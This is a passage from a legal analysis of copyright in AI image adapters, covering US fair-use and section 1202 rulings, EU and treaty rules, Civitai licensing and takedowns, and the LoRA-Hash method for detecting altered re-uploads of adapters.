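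EVOX accuses Hugging Face only of contributing to other people's infringement by hosting Stable Diffusion itself. This resembles the claims against the Chinese platforms in the Ultraman and Medusa cases, but the legal test is different. The other defendants argue that, under the Supreme Court's decision in Cox v. Sony, a supplier must have intended the infringement. A general host of two million models probably has no such intent, so EVOX would struggle to hold it liable under that test. Intent would be easier to allege against a site that promoted adapters for a particular character.

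Artists can complain about a dataset more easily than about an adapter. Some makers publish their training pictures alongside the adapter, and an illustrator who finds their own drawings there can object to them as ordinary copies.

### Fair use and one artist's drawings

Stability's request that the EVOX court find fair use before anyone has gathered evidence is ambitious. In another dispute over an AI-generated image, a district court held that fair use was "not ripe for determination" at this stage, according to Mondaq's *Alcon Entertainment LLC v. Tesla Inc*. Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026) reports that a California judge also let the copyright and trade mark claims in Getty's American lawsuit against Stability proceed past this stage in April 2026.

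When a court reaches the question of fair use, it considers the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much of the work the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Purpose and market effect have mattered most in the AI cases so far.

In its May 2025 report, the Copyright Office treats training as a range of uses with different purposes. Training a general model on a large and varied collection will often be transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose, and this favours fair use. At the other end of the range, the Office gives the example of an image model trained further on pictures from a popular animated series so that it will draw the series' characters, which is almost exactly a character adapter. The Office finds it hard to see this as transformative unless the aim is to comment on or parody the original.

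An adapter trained on one illustrator's drawings falls between these examples. Its maker can argue that it learns a style and produces new scenes. But people use those scenes for the same purposes as the illustrator's own pictures, such as book covers and posters, and the Office considers training a model to produce work for the same audience "at best, modestly transformative".

Two federal judges in California ruled on training in June 2025, both in cases about books and language models. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup called the training highly transformative and found it to be fair use, but he did not extend this finding to millions of pirated books that Anthropic had kept in a permanent library. By the same reasoning, a model maker who takes drawings from a site that leaks paid content would be in a worse position than one who buys a copy of the artist's book.

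Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in Kadrey v. Meta, but only because the authors had brought too little evidence of harm to their market. Chhabria thought a model could harm authors by flooding the market with competing work, even if it copied none of their sentences. EVOX quotes his statement in that ruling that a model that makes good images on demand could "greatly affect the market for such images".

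Alsup had rejected this theory, comparing the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books. The Copyright Office accepts the theory but admits that it is uncharted territory. An illustrator's chances would therefore depend partly on which judge heard the case.

If a court accepts the theory, one artist may find it easier to prove harm than a large group of authors. Chhabria doubted that AI-written books would take many sales from famous authors, because readers look for those authors by name. A single-artist adapter, however, is aimed at people who want that artist's work. The artist could show commission income before and after the adapter's release, messages from clients who used it instead of hiring the artist, and the number of downloads. This evidence would not be conclusive, since the market for illustration may have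 fallen for other reasons, but the authors in Kadrey had nothing comparable.

The judges and the Copyright Office also disagree about lost licence fees. EVOX says that free copying undermines its ability to license photographs for AI training. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count such losses, and Chhabria called the argument circular because an author loses a fee only if the law already requires one. The Office would count the loss where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. In 2023, Getty launched an image generator trained on its own licensed pictures, which is some evidence of such a market for large photo libraries. An illustrator could offer similar evidence by selling an official adapter.

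Neither of the book cases involved a model that gave users substantial copies of the claimants' work. An adapter that reproduces particular drawings would be much harder to defend, whatever a court thought about market flooding. The adapter's maker must also prove fair use, and may struggle to show that the adapter learned only a style without a record of the training pictures and settings.

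## A 3D artist's suit against Meta: the law on removing copyright information

An illustrator in the United States who hasn't registered a drawing usually can't claim statutory damages when someone copies it. Another option is to sue under section 1202 of the US Copyright Act, which protects copyright management information, such as an artist's name or licence terms, with damages of $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation. The 3D artist Austin Beaulier sued Meta under this section in 2026. A judge dismissed the claim in August because Meta had apparently lost the information as a side effect of preparing his work for AI training.

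### Four hundred models marked "NoAI"

Beaulier builds digital models of real objects and places from photographs. He has published more than 400 of them on Sketchfab, a site for sharing 3D models, under a licence that lets people reuse them if they credit him. In February 2023, Sketchfab introduced a "NoAI" tag, which adds a machine-readable notice to a model's webpage prohibiting use of the model for generative AI. According to his *Class Action Complaint* (2026), Beaulier added the tag to every model by hand. Shortly afterwards, he found many of them listed in Objaverse, a research dataset.

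Its successor, Objaverse-XL, covers more than 10 million 3D files and keeps links to the pages they came from. Meta has said it used about 2.7 million shapes derived from Objaverse-XL to train SAM 3D, which turns a photograph into a 3D object. Beaulier alleges that Meta followed the links, downloaded the files and converted them for training, losing the creators' names and licence terms in the process. He sued on 26 March 2026 on behalf of all creators in the same position. AI Law Wiki's *Beaulier v NVIDIA et al* lists parallel suits against Nvidia, Microsoft and Roblox.

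Beaulier sued under section 1202 rather than for copyright infringement, which would normally have required him to register the models first. Few people who share 3D models register them, and the complaint argues that section 1202 doesn't require registration. If each of 400 models counted as one violation, the damages for his work alone would be between $1 million and $10 million.

### What section 1202 forbids

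Copyright management information includes a work's title, the names of its author and owner, and the terms for using it. It also includes identifying numbers or symbols that refer to any of these, which could cover some watermarks. It doesn't include personal information about the work's users. The information must be "conveyed in connection with" a copy or display of the work, so a notice on the same webpage can qualify.

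In August 2026, a federal appeals court considered whether a web address can qualify as copyright information. In *Emmerich Newspapers, Incorporated v. Particle Media, Incorporated*, Judge Stephen Higginson (2026) wrote that it can, but only if it clearly conveys the kind of information the statute lists.

Someone who sues over removal has to prove that the defendant intentionally removed or altered the copyright information, and knew or had reasonable grounds to know that doing so would encourage, assist or hide copyright infringement. Section 1202 separately bans distributing works when the distributor knows that someone has removed the information without permission, and knows or has reasonable grounds to know that distributing them would encourage, assist or hide infringement.

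The ban on false copyright information is harder to break by accident, because it applies only to someone who knows that the information is false and intends it to encourage, assist or hide infringement. It would probably cover a person who puts their own watermark on an illustrator's drawings and sells them, but it would not cover an adapter maker who mistakenly believes that they own a picture.

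### Why the claim against Meta failed

Loeb & Loeb's *Beaulier v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) reports that the court accepted the NoAI tag and the licence details as copyright management information. It also found that Beaulier had adequately alleged that Meta removed them, but not that Meta did so intentionally. Meta had converted the files to make them usable for training, and the information disappeared because the process treated every file alike.

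The court relied on one of its own earlier decisions, in which cropping photographs into thumbnails had cut off copyright information. Beaulier's complaint also made Meta's defence easier. In it, Beaulier calls the loss of the information a "foreseeable and inherent consequence" of training on large collections of creative work, which comes close to describing a side effect. Beaulier also repeatedly alleges that Meta "removed, failed to preserve, or disregarded" the information, but the law doesn't ban a company from merely ignoring a NoAI tag.

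Beaulier's distribution claim had a similar problem. His complaint says the law forbids "otherwise using" works that have lost their copyright information, but those words aren't in the statute, which forbids distributing the works, importing them for distribution or performing them publicly. The court held that distribution means transferring a work to the public, for example by selling or lending it, and Beaulier had alleged only that Meta used the models internally.

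The court's view of intention protects many ordinary websites, which routinely discard metadata when they shrink or convert uploaded pictures. The law professor Tushnet (2026), in *5th Circuit puts its own spin on the server test*, notes that courts have refused to treat this as a violation. But in AI training, the court's view oddly gives a company that automatically strips the names from millions of files a better defence than a hobbyist who crops the signatures off eighty drawings so that an adapter won't reproduce them.

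Claimants have a better chance if they can suggest a motive for the removal. In Kadrey v. Meta, the writers suing Meta alleged that it had removed copyright information from their books to stop its language model from printing that information and revealing what it was trained on. The court found this "a reasonable, if not particularly strong, inference" and let the claim proceed (Dickstein, 2025, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*).

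That claim failed in June 2025 because the court held that its ruling that the training was fair use defeated the removal claim too (Sookman, 2025, *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles*). If the copying is lawful, removing a name doesn't conceal an infringement. An illustrator who sues an adapter maker under section 1202 may therefore still have to argue about fair use.

Judge Charles Breyer gave Beaulier 21 days to amend his claims, according to MLex's *Meta wins dismissal of AI training copyright suit, but amendment permitted* (2026). The deadline fell in mid-September, and it is unclear whether Beaulier met it. To fix the removal claim, he would need facts suggesting that Meta targeted the copyright information, such as a step in its software that deleted only names and licences. To fix the distribution claim, he would have to allege that Meta gave the converted files to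 the public.

### Whether the copy must be identical

A group of programmers also invoked section 1202 when they sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot, a coding assistant trained on public code. Much of that code came with licences requiring anyone who copied it to include the author's name and copyright notice. The programmers complained that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code without either.

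*Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2024) reports that the district court dismissed the programmers' section 1202 claim because it read the section as covering only identical copies, and the programmers hadn't plausibly alleged any. The publishers' association STM argued on appeal that the statute doesn't require copies to be identical. If it did, a copyist could remove an artist's name, change one small detail of the picture and avoid liability.

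The appeals court upheld the dismissal on 16 September 2026, but focused on whether anyone had removed information from an existing copy. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Judge Eric Miller (2026) concluded that Copilot creates new works that never contained the programmers' names or licences. The complaint included examples of "essentially verbatim" code, so even a very close copy isn't enough by itself. CCIA, an industry group that supported the defendants, adds in *Doe v. Github* (2026) that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence of removal.

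The same reasoning makes it hard to use section 1202 against an adapter's output. If an adapter generates a close copy of a drawing without the artist's signature, the artist may have a good infringement claim, but nobody has necessarily removed a signature. By contrast, a person who downloads the drawing, erases the signature and changes a few colours has removed it from a signed copy.

The programmers also argued that the companies had removed the information earlier, while preparing the code for training. The appeals court refused to consider this argument because the programmers had raised it too late. Beaulier's claim concerns that earlier stage, so the GitHub ruling doesn't decide it.

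### A signature, a hidden mark and two adapter watermarks

A signature on a painting is the easiest example of copyright information because it names the author and appears on the work itself. The US definition covers information "including in digital form", which implies that paint on canvas can qualify too. Someone who deliberately crops the signature out of a photograph of the painting before selling prints would probably violate section 1202. An adapter maker who resizes every training picture to the same square and happens to cut off some signatures could use Meta's defence.

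A **hidden mark in a published artwork** also accompanies a protected work, but it has to convey information about that work. HMARK's short message could count as an identifying number if a register linked it to the artist. DIAGNOSIS's slight warping carries no message, so a court that followed the reasoning about web addresses might decide that it doesn't clearly convey an author's name or any other listed information.

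Secrecy also makes intent hard to prove. People can't intentionally remove a mark they don't know about, and most hidden marks disappear during fine-tuning even when no one tries to remove them. An artist could reduce this problem by stating publicly that the pictures contain an ownership watermark, while keeping the detector private. If an adapter maker then ran the pictures through a watermark-removal program, that would be strong evidence of intent.

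Before applying section 1202 to a **mark in an adapter's weights**, a court would have to decide whether the adapter is a copyrighted work. Section 1202 protects information about works, and under the GitHub ruling, a removal claim must involve copies of "existing protected works". If weights have no copyright, which the discussion of Douyin v. Yiruike suggested is likely in the United States, a reseller could probably remove a LoRA-Key message without violating section 1202. The reseller would also have no infringement of the adapter to hide.

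If an illustrator trained the adapter on their own drawings and its weights contain copies of some of them, the message could still identify their owner. A maker who trained on someone else's work and claimed to own the copies might be supplying false information.

An AuthenLoRA message that identifies only the customer may fall outside the legal definition of copyright management information, which excludes personal information about users. The maker could use some of the message's 48 bits for a fixed number that identifies the owner, although this would leave fewer bits for telling customers apart.

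The same question arises for a mark in a generated image, but the work at issue is now the image. If no human contributed enough to the image, it has no copyright under US law for the mark to manage. If the person who generated it did contribute enough, that person is probably the author, but an AuthenLoRA or LoRA-Key message names the adapter's maker. The mark would then correctly identify the image's source, but not its author or owner. The adapter's maker would have a better argument if the image closely reproduced one of the maker's own drawings.

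### The treaty and the European rule

Article 12 of the 1996 WIPO Copyright Treaty requires member countries to provide remedies against removing "electronic rights management information". The European Union's version is Article 7 of its 2001 copyright directive. An artist would normally sue under the national law that implements these rules.

| | Section 1202 (US) | WIPO Article 12 | EU Article 7 |
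|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the information | Any, including digital | Electronic | Electronic |
| State of mind for removal | Intentional | Knowing | Knowing |
| Required link to infringement | Yes, of US copyright law | Yes, of rights under the treaty or the Berne Convention | Yes, of copyright, related rights or the database right |
| False information | Banned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

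All three rules cover numbers or codes that stand for the relevant information, so a watermark's message could qualify under any of them. A painted signature is less certain to qualify under the treaty and the directive, because it isn't electronic until someone photographs or scans the painting.

The difference between "intentional" and "knowing" could matter in a case like Beaulier's. If a company knows that its software will delete every creator's name, an EU claimant could argue that the company removes the information knowingly, whatever the software is for. National courts might disagree. The claimant would also have to prove the link to infringement, and might be unable to if the exception for text and data mining covered the copying.

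Article 7 could also protect the maker of a large collection of captioned training pictures. If the collection qualifies for the EU database right, Article 7 covers information identifying its owner. Article 7 is less likely to help with adapter weights, which probably qualify for neither copyright nor the database right.

Neither Article 12 nor Article 7 expressly requires an identical copy. But both refer to removing or altering information, so a court could read them the way the American appeals court read section 1202. STM's objection to the identical-copy rule is therefore stronger than any argument that the treaty requires an AI system to add an author's name to every similar output.

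### Marks that identify and locks that control access

A watermark can tell people who owns a picture, but it doesn't stop them from opening the file or training on it, as a password or encryption can. A separate provision, section 1201, bans getting around technical measures that control access to a copyrighted work. The treaty and the directive also deal with such measures separately, in Article 11 and Article 6 respectively.

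The claimant in an access case doesn't have to prove the two mental states that section 1202 requires for removing copyright information. In October 2026, a federal judge in California let video creators continue a lawsuit accusing ByteDance of scraping millions of YouTube videos to train AI. Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* reports that the judge found it plausible that ByteDance had bypassed at least some of YouTube's technical protections.

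The image service in *Beyond Semantic Prompts*, which gives trial users only blurred previews, combines a digital lock with an identifying mark. Section 1201 might cover the lock, but only if the lock protects a copyrighted work.

Sketchfab's NoAI tag marks a model as off limits for AI training but doesn't prevent copying. When Beaulier complained about finding his models in Objaverse, Sketchfab told him it had limited ability to stop people from copying them. He ended the free downloads and moved many of the models into the site's paid store. This made them harder to collect for training, but fewer potential clients saw his work.

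## Civitai: licences, takedowns and the detection of re-uploaded adapters

Sketchfab could do little for Beaulier once other people had copied his models. Civitai, the most active site for sharing image adapters, gives makers more control over their files and can remove a copy without waiting for a court. These powers matter to makers in the United States, who probably have no copyright in the weights.

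An imaginary adapter called Inkwash makes Stable Diffusion 1.5 draw in a loose ink style. Its maker publishes it on Civitai. A stranger downloads the file, changes some of the weights slightly and uploads the result as Midnight Brush.

### The permissions a maker can set

In 2025, Civitai's publishing form let creators decide whether users had to credit them and whether users could share merges, which combine an adapter with other models. Separate settings controlled whether users could sell the generated images, offer the adapter through a paid image service, or sell the adapter file itself.

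Some makers write their own licences instead. One, written by a Civitai user and reproduced in the public licence collection ScanCode LicenseDB, lets people run the model on their own hardware and sell the pictures. They need a paid licence to merge the model, train it further, redistribute it or offer it through a hosted service, even a free one. The licence also bans distillation, but people who buy the pictures have not agreed to the licence and could train their own adapters on them.

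A maker can also withhold the file from the public. Civitai's *Introducing Usage Control* (2025) announced an option that lets people generate pictures with an adapter on Civitai but not download the weights. If Inkwash's maker had chosen this, the stranger would have had no file to alter. The maker would also have a better trade secret claim if the weights leaked. But people who generate pictures on their own computers couldn't use Inkwash.

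Makers have less control over adapters they share on Stability AI's own services. The company's *Terms of Service* give it an irrevocable licence to host a shared adapter and make it available to other users, so the maker may be unable to withdraw the file later. As between the maker and the company, the maker is solely responsible for the adapter and for the pictures people make with it.

### The base model's licence

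Inkwash's maker also has to follow the licence of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the CreativeML Open RAIL-M. According to SK Telecom's *CreativeML Open RAIL-M Guide*, people may use, change and distribute the model, including commercially, but not for certain illegal or harmful purposes. Anyone who distributes a derivative model must pass on the same restrictions.

The base model's licence lets people add their own terms to their modifications, as long as they keep the original restrictions. An adapter's maker can therefore ban commercial use even though the base model's licence allows it. Users sometimes dispute the maker's right to do this. Inkwash's maker, for example, can ask users not to resell the adapter, although enforcing this is harder.

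An adapter's users may have to check several licences. For example, ScanCode LicenseDB includes the terms of a maker who supplies models to supporters on the payment site Ko-fi. Those terms require users to follow the licences of the underlying base models, such as SDXL, but the maker doesn't promise that those licences are accurate or still valid.

A base model's licence terms can affect people who build on the model even if nobody sues, because Civitai acts on those terms. In 2024, Civitai refused to host models derived from Stable Diffusion 3 while the licence was unclear. Landian News' *Stability AI Announces New License Agreement* reports that Stability AI then issued new terms allowing free commercial use by businesses with annual revenue under $1 million.

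Another change in Stability's rules had wider effects in July 2025, when Civitai stopped offering the company's "Core Models" in its image generator. Civitai also said it would remove the sexual and other adult images that people had made with them, fewer than 6,000 in total. The change also affected 563 adapters, merges and other derivatives. A maker who followed every rule at publication can therefore still be affected when the base model's developer changes its policy.

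### Enforcing a licence without copyright

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that licences for AI models are much weaker than they look. When they wrote, some companies had suspended accounts for breaking their terms, but no model developer had sought damages or a court order.

Open-source software licences rely on the software's copyright. Copying the software without permission is infringement, and the licence gives permission only to people who follow its conditions. The copyright owner can therefore enforce those conditions even against a stranger who never agreed to them. If Inkwash's weights have no copyright, a stranger doesn't need permission to copy them, so the maker can't use copyright to enforce the licence's conditions.

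Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably doesn't protect weights. Besides the lack of a human author, they point out that weights are functional, and US copyright doesn't protect a procedure or method of operation. *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the Texas Law Review's online edition, also finds no natural place for weights in existing law, calling them "neither expressive works nor discrete inventions".

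An illustrator whose adapter has memorised their own drawings may still be able to rely on the copyright in those drawings. Henderson and Lemley doubt that AI companies would make a similar argument about works they own, because that argument would help the artists and authors who are suing them.

Most other makers would have to rely on a contract. The argument for contracts is that people can make binding promises about things nobody owns, as the buyer of the telephone directory did in ProCD v. Zeidenberg. Henderson and Lemley accept that US courts usually enforce online terms if the user had reasonable notice of them, and that companies can easily give that notice.

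How a site presents its terms therefore matters. The federal appeals court for the western states enforces "clickwrap" agreements, which users must click to accept, but not "browsewrap" terms, which just appear on a site. Terms mentioned beside a sign-in button fall in between. If Inkwash's permissions appear only as a list on its download page, they look more like browsewrap. Civitai can require its users to follow those permissions as part of its own terms, but Inkwash's maker isn't necessarily a party to that agreement.

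Even a contract that the user clicked to accept can fail because of preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides equivalent rights under state law. The rule can apply to material that has no copyright, because it is partly meant to stop states from protecting what Congress left free to use. Courts usually ask whether the contract claim requires something that a copyright claim doesn't.

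American courts disagree about when copyright law preempts contract claims. The website Genius displayed song lyrics it didn't own, under terms that banned copying. When it sued Google for taking them, the federal appeals court in New York held that the contract claim was preempted because Genius was trying to control reproduction. A ban on re-uploading Inkwash looks very similar. Courts that follow ProCD would be more likely to enforce the ban, since they distinguish a private agreement from a right that binds everyone.

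In X Corp. v. Bright Data (2024), a California judge used a broader test and asked whether enforcing X's terms would undermine copyright law. X didn't own its users' public posts but wanted to stop Bright Data from collecting them. The judge rejected X's claims, partly because X wanted to be paid for the data.

The table applies Henderson and Lemley's analysis to promises that Inkwash's maker might ask a downloader to make.

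| Promise | Prospects in a US court |
|---|---|
| To pay a stated price for commercial use | Good in most courts, which usually treat a promise to pay as something extra |
| Not to use Inkwash to impersonate or deceive people | Fairly good, because the promise protects people from harm and not only the maker's control of the file |
| Not to re-upload the file | Depends on the court, because the promise resembles copyright's control over copying and distribution |
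| Not to share merges | Depends on the court, because the promise resembles copyright's control over adaptations |

A maker who wants income from businesses would do better to sell a commercial licence at a stated price than to ban commercial use. Henderson and Lemley point out that a ban excludes some users no matter how much they are willing to pay, which makes it look more like an attempt to create a property right.

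None of these promises binds someone who downloads Midnight Brush without knowing where it came from. Courts have sometimes enforced contract terms against later users of software, generally where the terms travel with the program and appear when that person uses it. An adapter is a file of numbers that another program loads, so it can't display terms itself. Henderson and Lemley say that people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing.

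They don't regret most of this, arguing that strict enforcement would discourage research and competition, and that it would be unfair for companies to train on the world's data while stopping others from learning from their models. The charge of unfairness also applies to a hobbyist who trained Inkwash on a stranger's drawings, though it is weaker against an illustrator who used their own.

### Reporting the copy

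Inkwash's maker would probably complain to Civitai before thinking about a lawsuit. US law encourages hosts to respond, because a host that follows the notice-and-takedown procedure can avoid paying damages for its users' copyright infringement.

U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* sets out the steps:

1. The copyright owner or their agent sends a notice identifying the work and the infringing material. They must say that the information is accurate and declare, under penalty of perjury, that they are authorised to act for the owner.
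2. The host promptly removes the material and tells the person who uploaded it.
3. The uploader can send a counter-notice if they believe the removal was a mistake.
4. After a valid counter-notice, the host restores the material within 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant has gone to court.

Goodyear (2025), in *Common Law Notice-and-Takedown*, notes that the host must also have a policy on repeat infringers. Another condition applies to hosts that can control the infringing activity and profit directly from it. That condition may be a bigger risk for Civitai's image generator than for a site that only stores files.

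Inkwash's maker has to name a copyrighted work, which makes the first step difficult. If the weights don't qualify, the maker might be able to name something else the stranger copied, such as a written description or a hand-drawn cover picture. That would justify removing the text or picture, but not necessarily the adapter. An illustrator could name their own drawings if Midnight Brush reproduces them.

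A source artist can use the same procedure against Inkwash itself. The artist can easily name a work, but should include a generated picture that closely matches it.

A host often can't tell whether a complaint is justified, so it has an incentive to remove the file and leave the two sides to argue. The maker of Inkwash could benefit from this even with a weak copyright claim, but so could the stranger, by reporting Inkwash as a copy of Midnight Brush. Someone who knowingly makes a false claim in a notice can be liable for damages, but the victim has to sue to recover them.

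Civitai can act against Midnight Brush without a copyright claim, because a site can set its own rules about copied uploads. If the stranger earns money through Civitai's creator programme, the *Creator Program v2 ToS* also lets the site withhold payouts when it suspects fraud. Users who engage in "deceptive practices" can lose their funds, their place in the programme or their account. Selling someone else's adapter under a new name seems to fit that description, but any penalty is at Civitai's discretion, and the terms give the adapter's maker no right to insist on one.

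### Complaints and access on Hugging Face

If the stranger posts Midnight Brush on Hugging Face instead, the maker can complain publicly on the file's page. In an undated example, *Copyright infringement*, freekhitman reported that an adapter "was taken without creator permission" and linked to the original on Civitai. freekhitman didn't identify a copyrighted work or say whether they represented the creator, so the report alone falls well short of a formal notice. But anyone who checks the page's discussions before downloading the file will see the warning.

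Hugging Face also publishes a log of takedown requests, described in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023). A maker can use such a log to see whether others have complained about the same uploader. These patterns are harder for outsiders to notice when complaints are private.

Makers on Hugging Face can require people to request access and accept conditions before downloading a file. The maker who supplies models through Ko-fi uses this feature to match each supporter's email address with a Hugging Face account, and approval takes about a minute. For Inkwash, this would provide a record of who received the file and evidence that they agreed to the terms, which a simple download page would not.

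The maker couldn't tell from the record which of a hundred approved users leaked the adapter. To identify the leaker, the maker would need to give each user a separately marked copy, as AuthenLoRA allows. A single shared download page isn't designed for this.

### Whose demands Civitai meets

Gorwa and Veale studied how Civitai, Hugging Face and the software site GitHub moderate AI models. They consider models unusually hard to moderate because a model can contain content and also serve as a general tool. A moderator can tell whether a picture breaks the rules by looking at it, but an adapter may produce thousands of harmless pictures and one close copy of an artist's drawing.

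A site like Civitai also has commercial reasons to accept as many adapters as possible, because each one gives people another reason to visit and generate pictures. Wagner and Cetinic studied more than 40 million pictures from the site. When Civitai removes a popular adapter, it loses some of those visits and pictures, whether a source artist or another adapter maker complained.

Events in 2025 showed that Civitai changes its rules quickly when it depends on those asking for the change. In May, it banned adapters that imitate real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* attributes the ban to new laws and pressure from payment companies. Civitai wrote in its announcement that "we have to comply" to stay widely accessible and keep paying creators. It responded just as directly to Stability's new rules two months later.

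An individual illustrator can't cut off Civitai's card payments or withdraw a base model. Popular adapter makers have a little more influence because they can publish elsewhere, and Usage Control suggests that Civitai wants to keep them. Usage Control protects these makers without requiring the site to judge who copied whom, but it doesn't protect the artists whose pictures the makers used.

Removing an adapter from one site also has limited effect if people keep copies. Users began organising an archive on the chat service Discord in May 2025, when Civitai signalled that its content rules would change, and the effort grew after Civitai announced its ban on adapters of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that hundreds of members were finding removed files and uploading them to Hugging Face, some with a program that transferred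 them in batches. Those files raised problems of consent rather than copyright, but the same program could move any adapter faster than its maker could find and report the copies by hand.

### A fingerprint made from the largest weights

Platforms can find exact copies automatically with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. Civitai uses SHA-256. Changing even one bit of an adapter produces a completely different hash, so comparing hashes would not connect Midnight Brush with Inkwash.

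*LoRA-Hash*, by He, Chen and colleagues, proposes a weight fingerprint that changes only slightly when the weights do. It relies on a pattern they observed in 500 adapters from Civitai, where most weight changes were close to zero and a few were very large. Removing many of the small values made little visible difference to the pictures, but removing a few of the largest ruined them. A copyist who wants Midnight Brush to keep working therefore has to leave most of the large values roughly as they were.

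The program multiplies the two thin matrices in each part of the adapter, B and A, to get the full weight change, BA, so the code does not depend on how the file splits BA into B and A. It then adjusts the numbers in each layer to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and joins them all into one long list.

Next, it cuts the list into equal segments and finds the largest and smallest values in each. It compares each segment's largest value with the next segment's, writing 1 if the first is greater and 0 if it isn't, and then does the same with the smallest values. N + 1 segments give N comparisons of each kind, so the code has 2N bits.

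Here is a made-up example with five segments, which gives eight bits.

| | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Segment 4 | Segment 5 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkwash, largest | 6.1 | 4.8 | 7.3 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 1010 |
| Inkwash, smallest | −5.2 | −6.7 | −4.1 | −4.9 | −7.0 | 1011 |
| Midnight Brush, largest | 6.0 | 4.9 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 1011 |
| Midnight Brush, smallest | −5.3 | −6.6 | −4.2 | −4.8 | −7.1 | 1011 |

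The first bit for Inkwash is 1 because 6.1 is greater than 4.8, and the second is 0 because 4.8 is less than 7.3. Every value in Midnight Brush differs slightly, but only one comparison has changed. The largest value in segment 4 is just below the largest in segment 5 in Inkwash, and just above it in Midnight Brush.

The program measures the difference between two codes by their Hamming distance, which is the share of bits that differ:

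D = differing bits / total bits

For Inkwash and Midnight Brush, D is 1/8, or 0.125. Two unrelated codes should differ in about half their bits, a distance near 0.5. He and colleagues suggest a threshold of about 0.04 for codes of at least 128 bits, so two 128-bit codes count as a match if they differ in at most five bits. Eight bits are too few for this threshold because a single difference exceeds it.

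If every bit behaved like a coin toss, unrelated adapters would almost never match at that threshold. In practice they match more often, because adapters made for the same base model share some structure. He and colleagues therefore also set thresholds from tests on unrelated adapters, which are better evidence than the coin-toss formula.

### How well it found altered copies

He and colleagues took 500 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Civitai and made 11 altered versions of each, giving 6,000 files including the originals. The alterations added noise, removed small values, simplified the matrices or rewrote them in an equivalent form. In the main test, LoRA-Hash found 99.4 per cent of the altered copies at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Two older fingerprinting methods found about 88 per cent.

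The main test may have been much smaller than the collection of 6,000 files suggests. The result of 99.43 per cent matches 175 out of 176, and most of the other methods' scores in the same test also match whole numbers out of 176. If LoRA-Hash missed one copy out of 176, its true miss rate could plausibly be between almost zero and about 3 per cent. Any rate in that range would still be good for a first check.

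Making each code took 118 milliseconds, compared with 168 for SHA-256. At that speed, one computer could process 5,000 uploads in about ten minutes. Testing the pictures each adapter produces would take far longer.

LoRA-Hash did much worse in a harder test that used only the benchmark's own adapters, finding 50.6 per cent of the copies at the same false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. He and colleagues regard this as a worst case, since most uploads to a real platform are unrelated and easier to tell apart. But Civitai has many adapters for the same popular characters and styles, so a platform should test the method on those before relying on the better figure.

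### False alarms on a large site

At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, LoRA-Hash would wrongly flag about five of 5,000 honest uploads. If the batch also contained 50 disguised copies, it would flag nearly all of them, and about one flag in eleven would be wrong. With only five disguised copies, about half the flags would be wrong. A moderator could review the flags from either batch in a day.

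An earlier fingerprint for neural networks in general would create more work. *Graph Embedded Structure Aware Perceptual Hashing for Neural Network Protection and Piracy* (Liu, 2025) reports a false alarm rate of 3 per cent, which would wrongly flag 150 of 5,000 honest uploads.

These estimates assume that the false positive rate of 0.1 per cent applies to each upload. However, LoRA-Hash compares pairs of adapters, and it is unclear from the paper whether the rate is per upload or per pair. If it is per pair, comparing one honest upload with 200,000 stored adapters would produce about 200 false matches. To keep the rate at 0.1 per cent per upload, the platform would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 200 million per comparison. A stricter threshold might achieve this, but it would miss more copies.

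### Copies that have been trained further

He and colleagues assume that the copyist doesn't train the adapter any further, because they consider this too expensive. This is doubtful for adapters, which hobbyists train at home from a few dozen pictures. Further training could change the order of many of the large values, and the published results don't show how much training would avoid a match. The four kinds of alteration also don't include merging Inkwash with another adapter, which is common among ordinary users.

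All the adapters in the test were for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The researchers plan to extend the method to SDXL and to language models. Until they do, the results give little evidence of how it performs on adapters for newer base models.

### What counts as a copy

The researchers used LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, to decide whether an altered adapter's pictures were similar enough for it to count as a copy. A score of zero means no difference. They classed an altered adapter as a malicious copy if it scored 0.20 or less, and as "transformative or broken" if it scored higher.

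This cutoff is useful for testing a detector, but it isn't a legal test. Damaging an adapter until its pictures look different doesn't give it the new purpose that "transformative" implies in US copyright law. Copying below the cutoff may be legal if the weights have no copyright and the person copying made no binding promise. In China, an Article 2 claim would depend on more than similarity.

The cutoff also applies to a comparison of pictures from Inkwash with pictures from Midnight Brush, not with the drawings used to train either adapter. Two independently trained adapters could both reproduce the same illustrator's work without matching, because their weights would be different.

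A match doesn't show who made the adapter first. If Inkwash's maker had sold it privately and the stranger had uploaded it to Civitai first, the system would flag the maker's own upload as the copy. A dated registration or the original training files could settle that dispute. The second uploader may also have had permission, since some makers allow others to share their files.

Civitai could hold an upload for review when LoRA-Hash finds a match, and ask both people for evidence. It could also send its LoRA-Hash codes to Hugging Face, which could check for altered copies without receiving the original adapters. He and colleagues tested LoRA-Hash on files downloaded from Civitai but don't report that any platform has adopted it.

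## California and EU rules on marking AI-generated images

Civitai mostly decides for itself what to do about a copied adapter, but a California rule on hosting platforms, due to start on 1 January 2027, may limit its freedom over the image generators it offers for download. The European Union already requires many image generators to mark their pictures. Both sets of rules concern marks that disclose that an image is AI-generated. Such marks can satisfy the law without identifying the adapter's maker or the artist whose drawings the maker used.

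### Large providers in California

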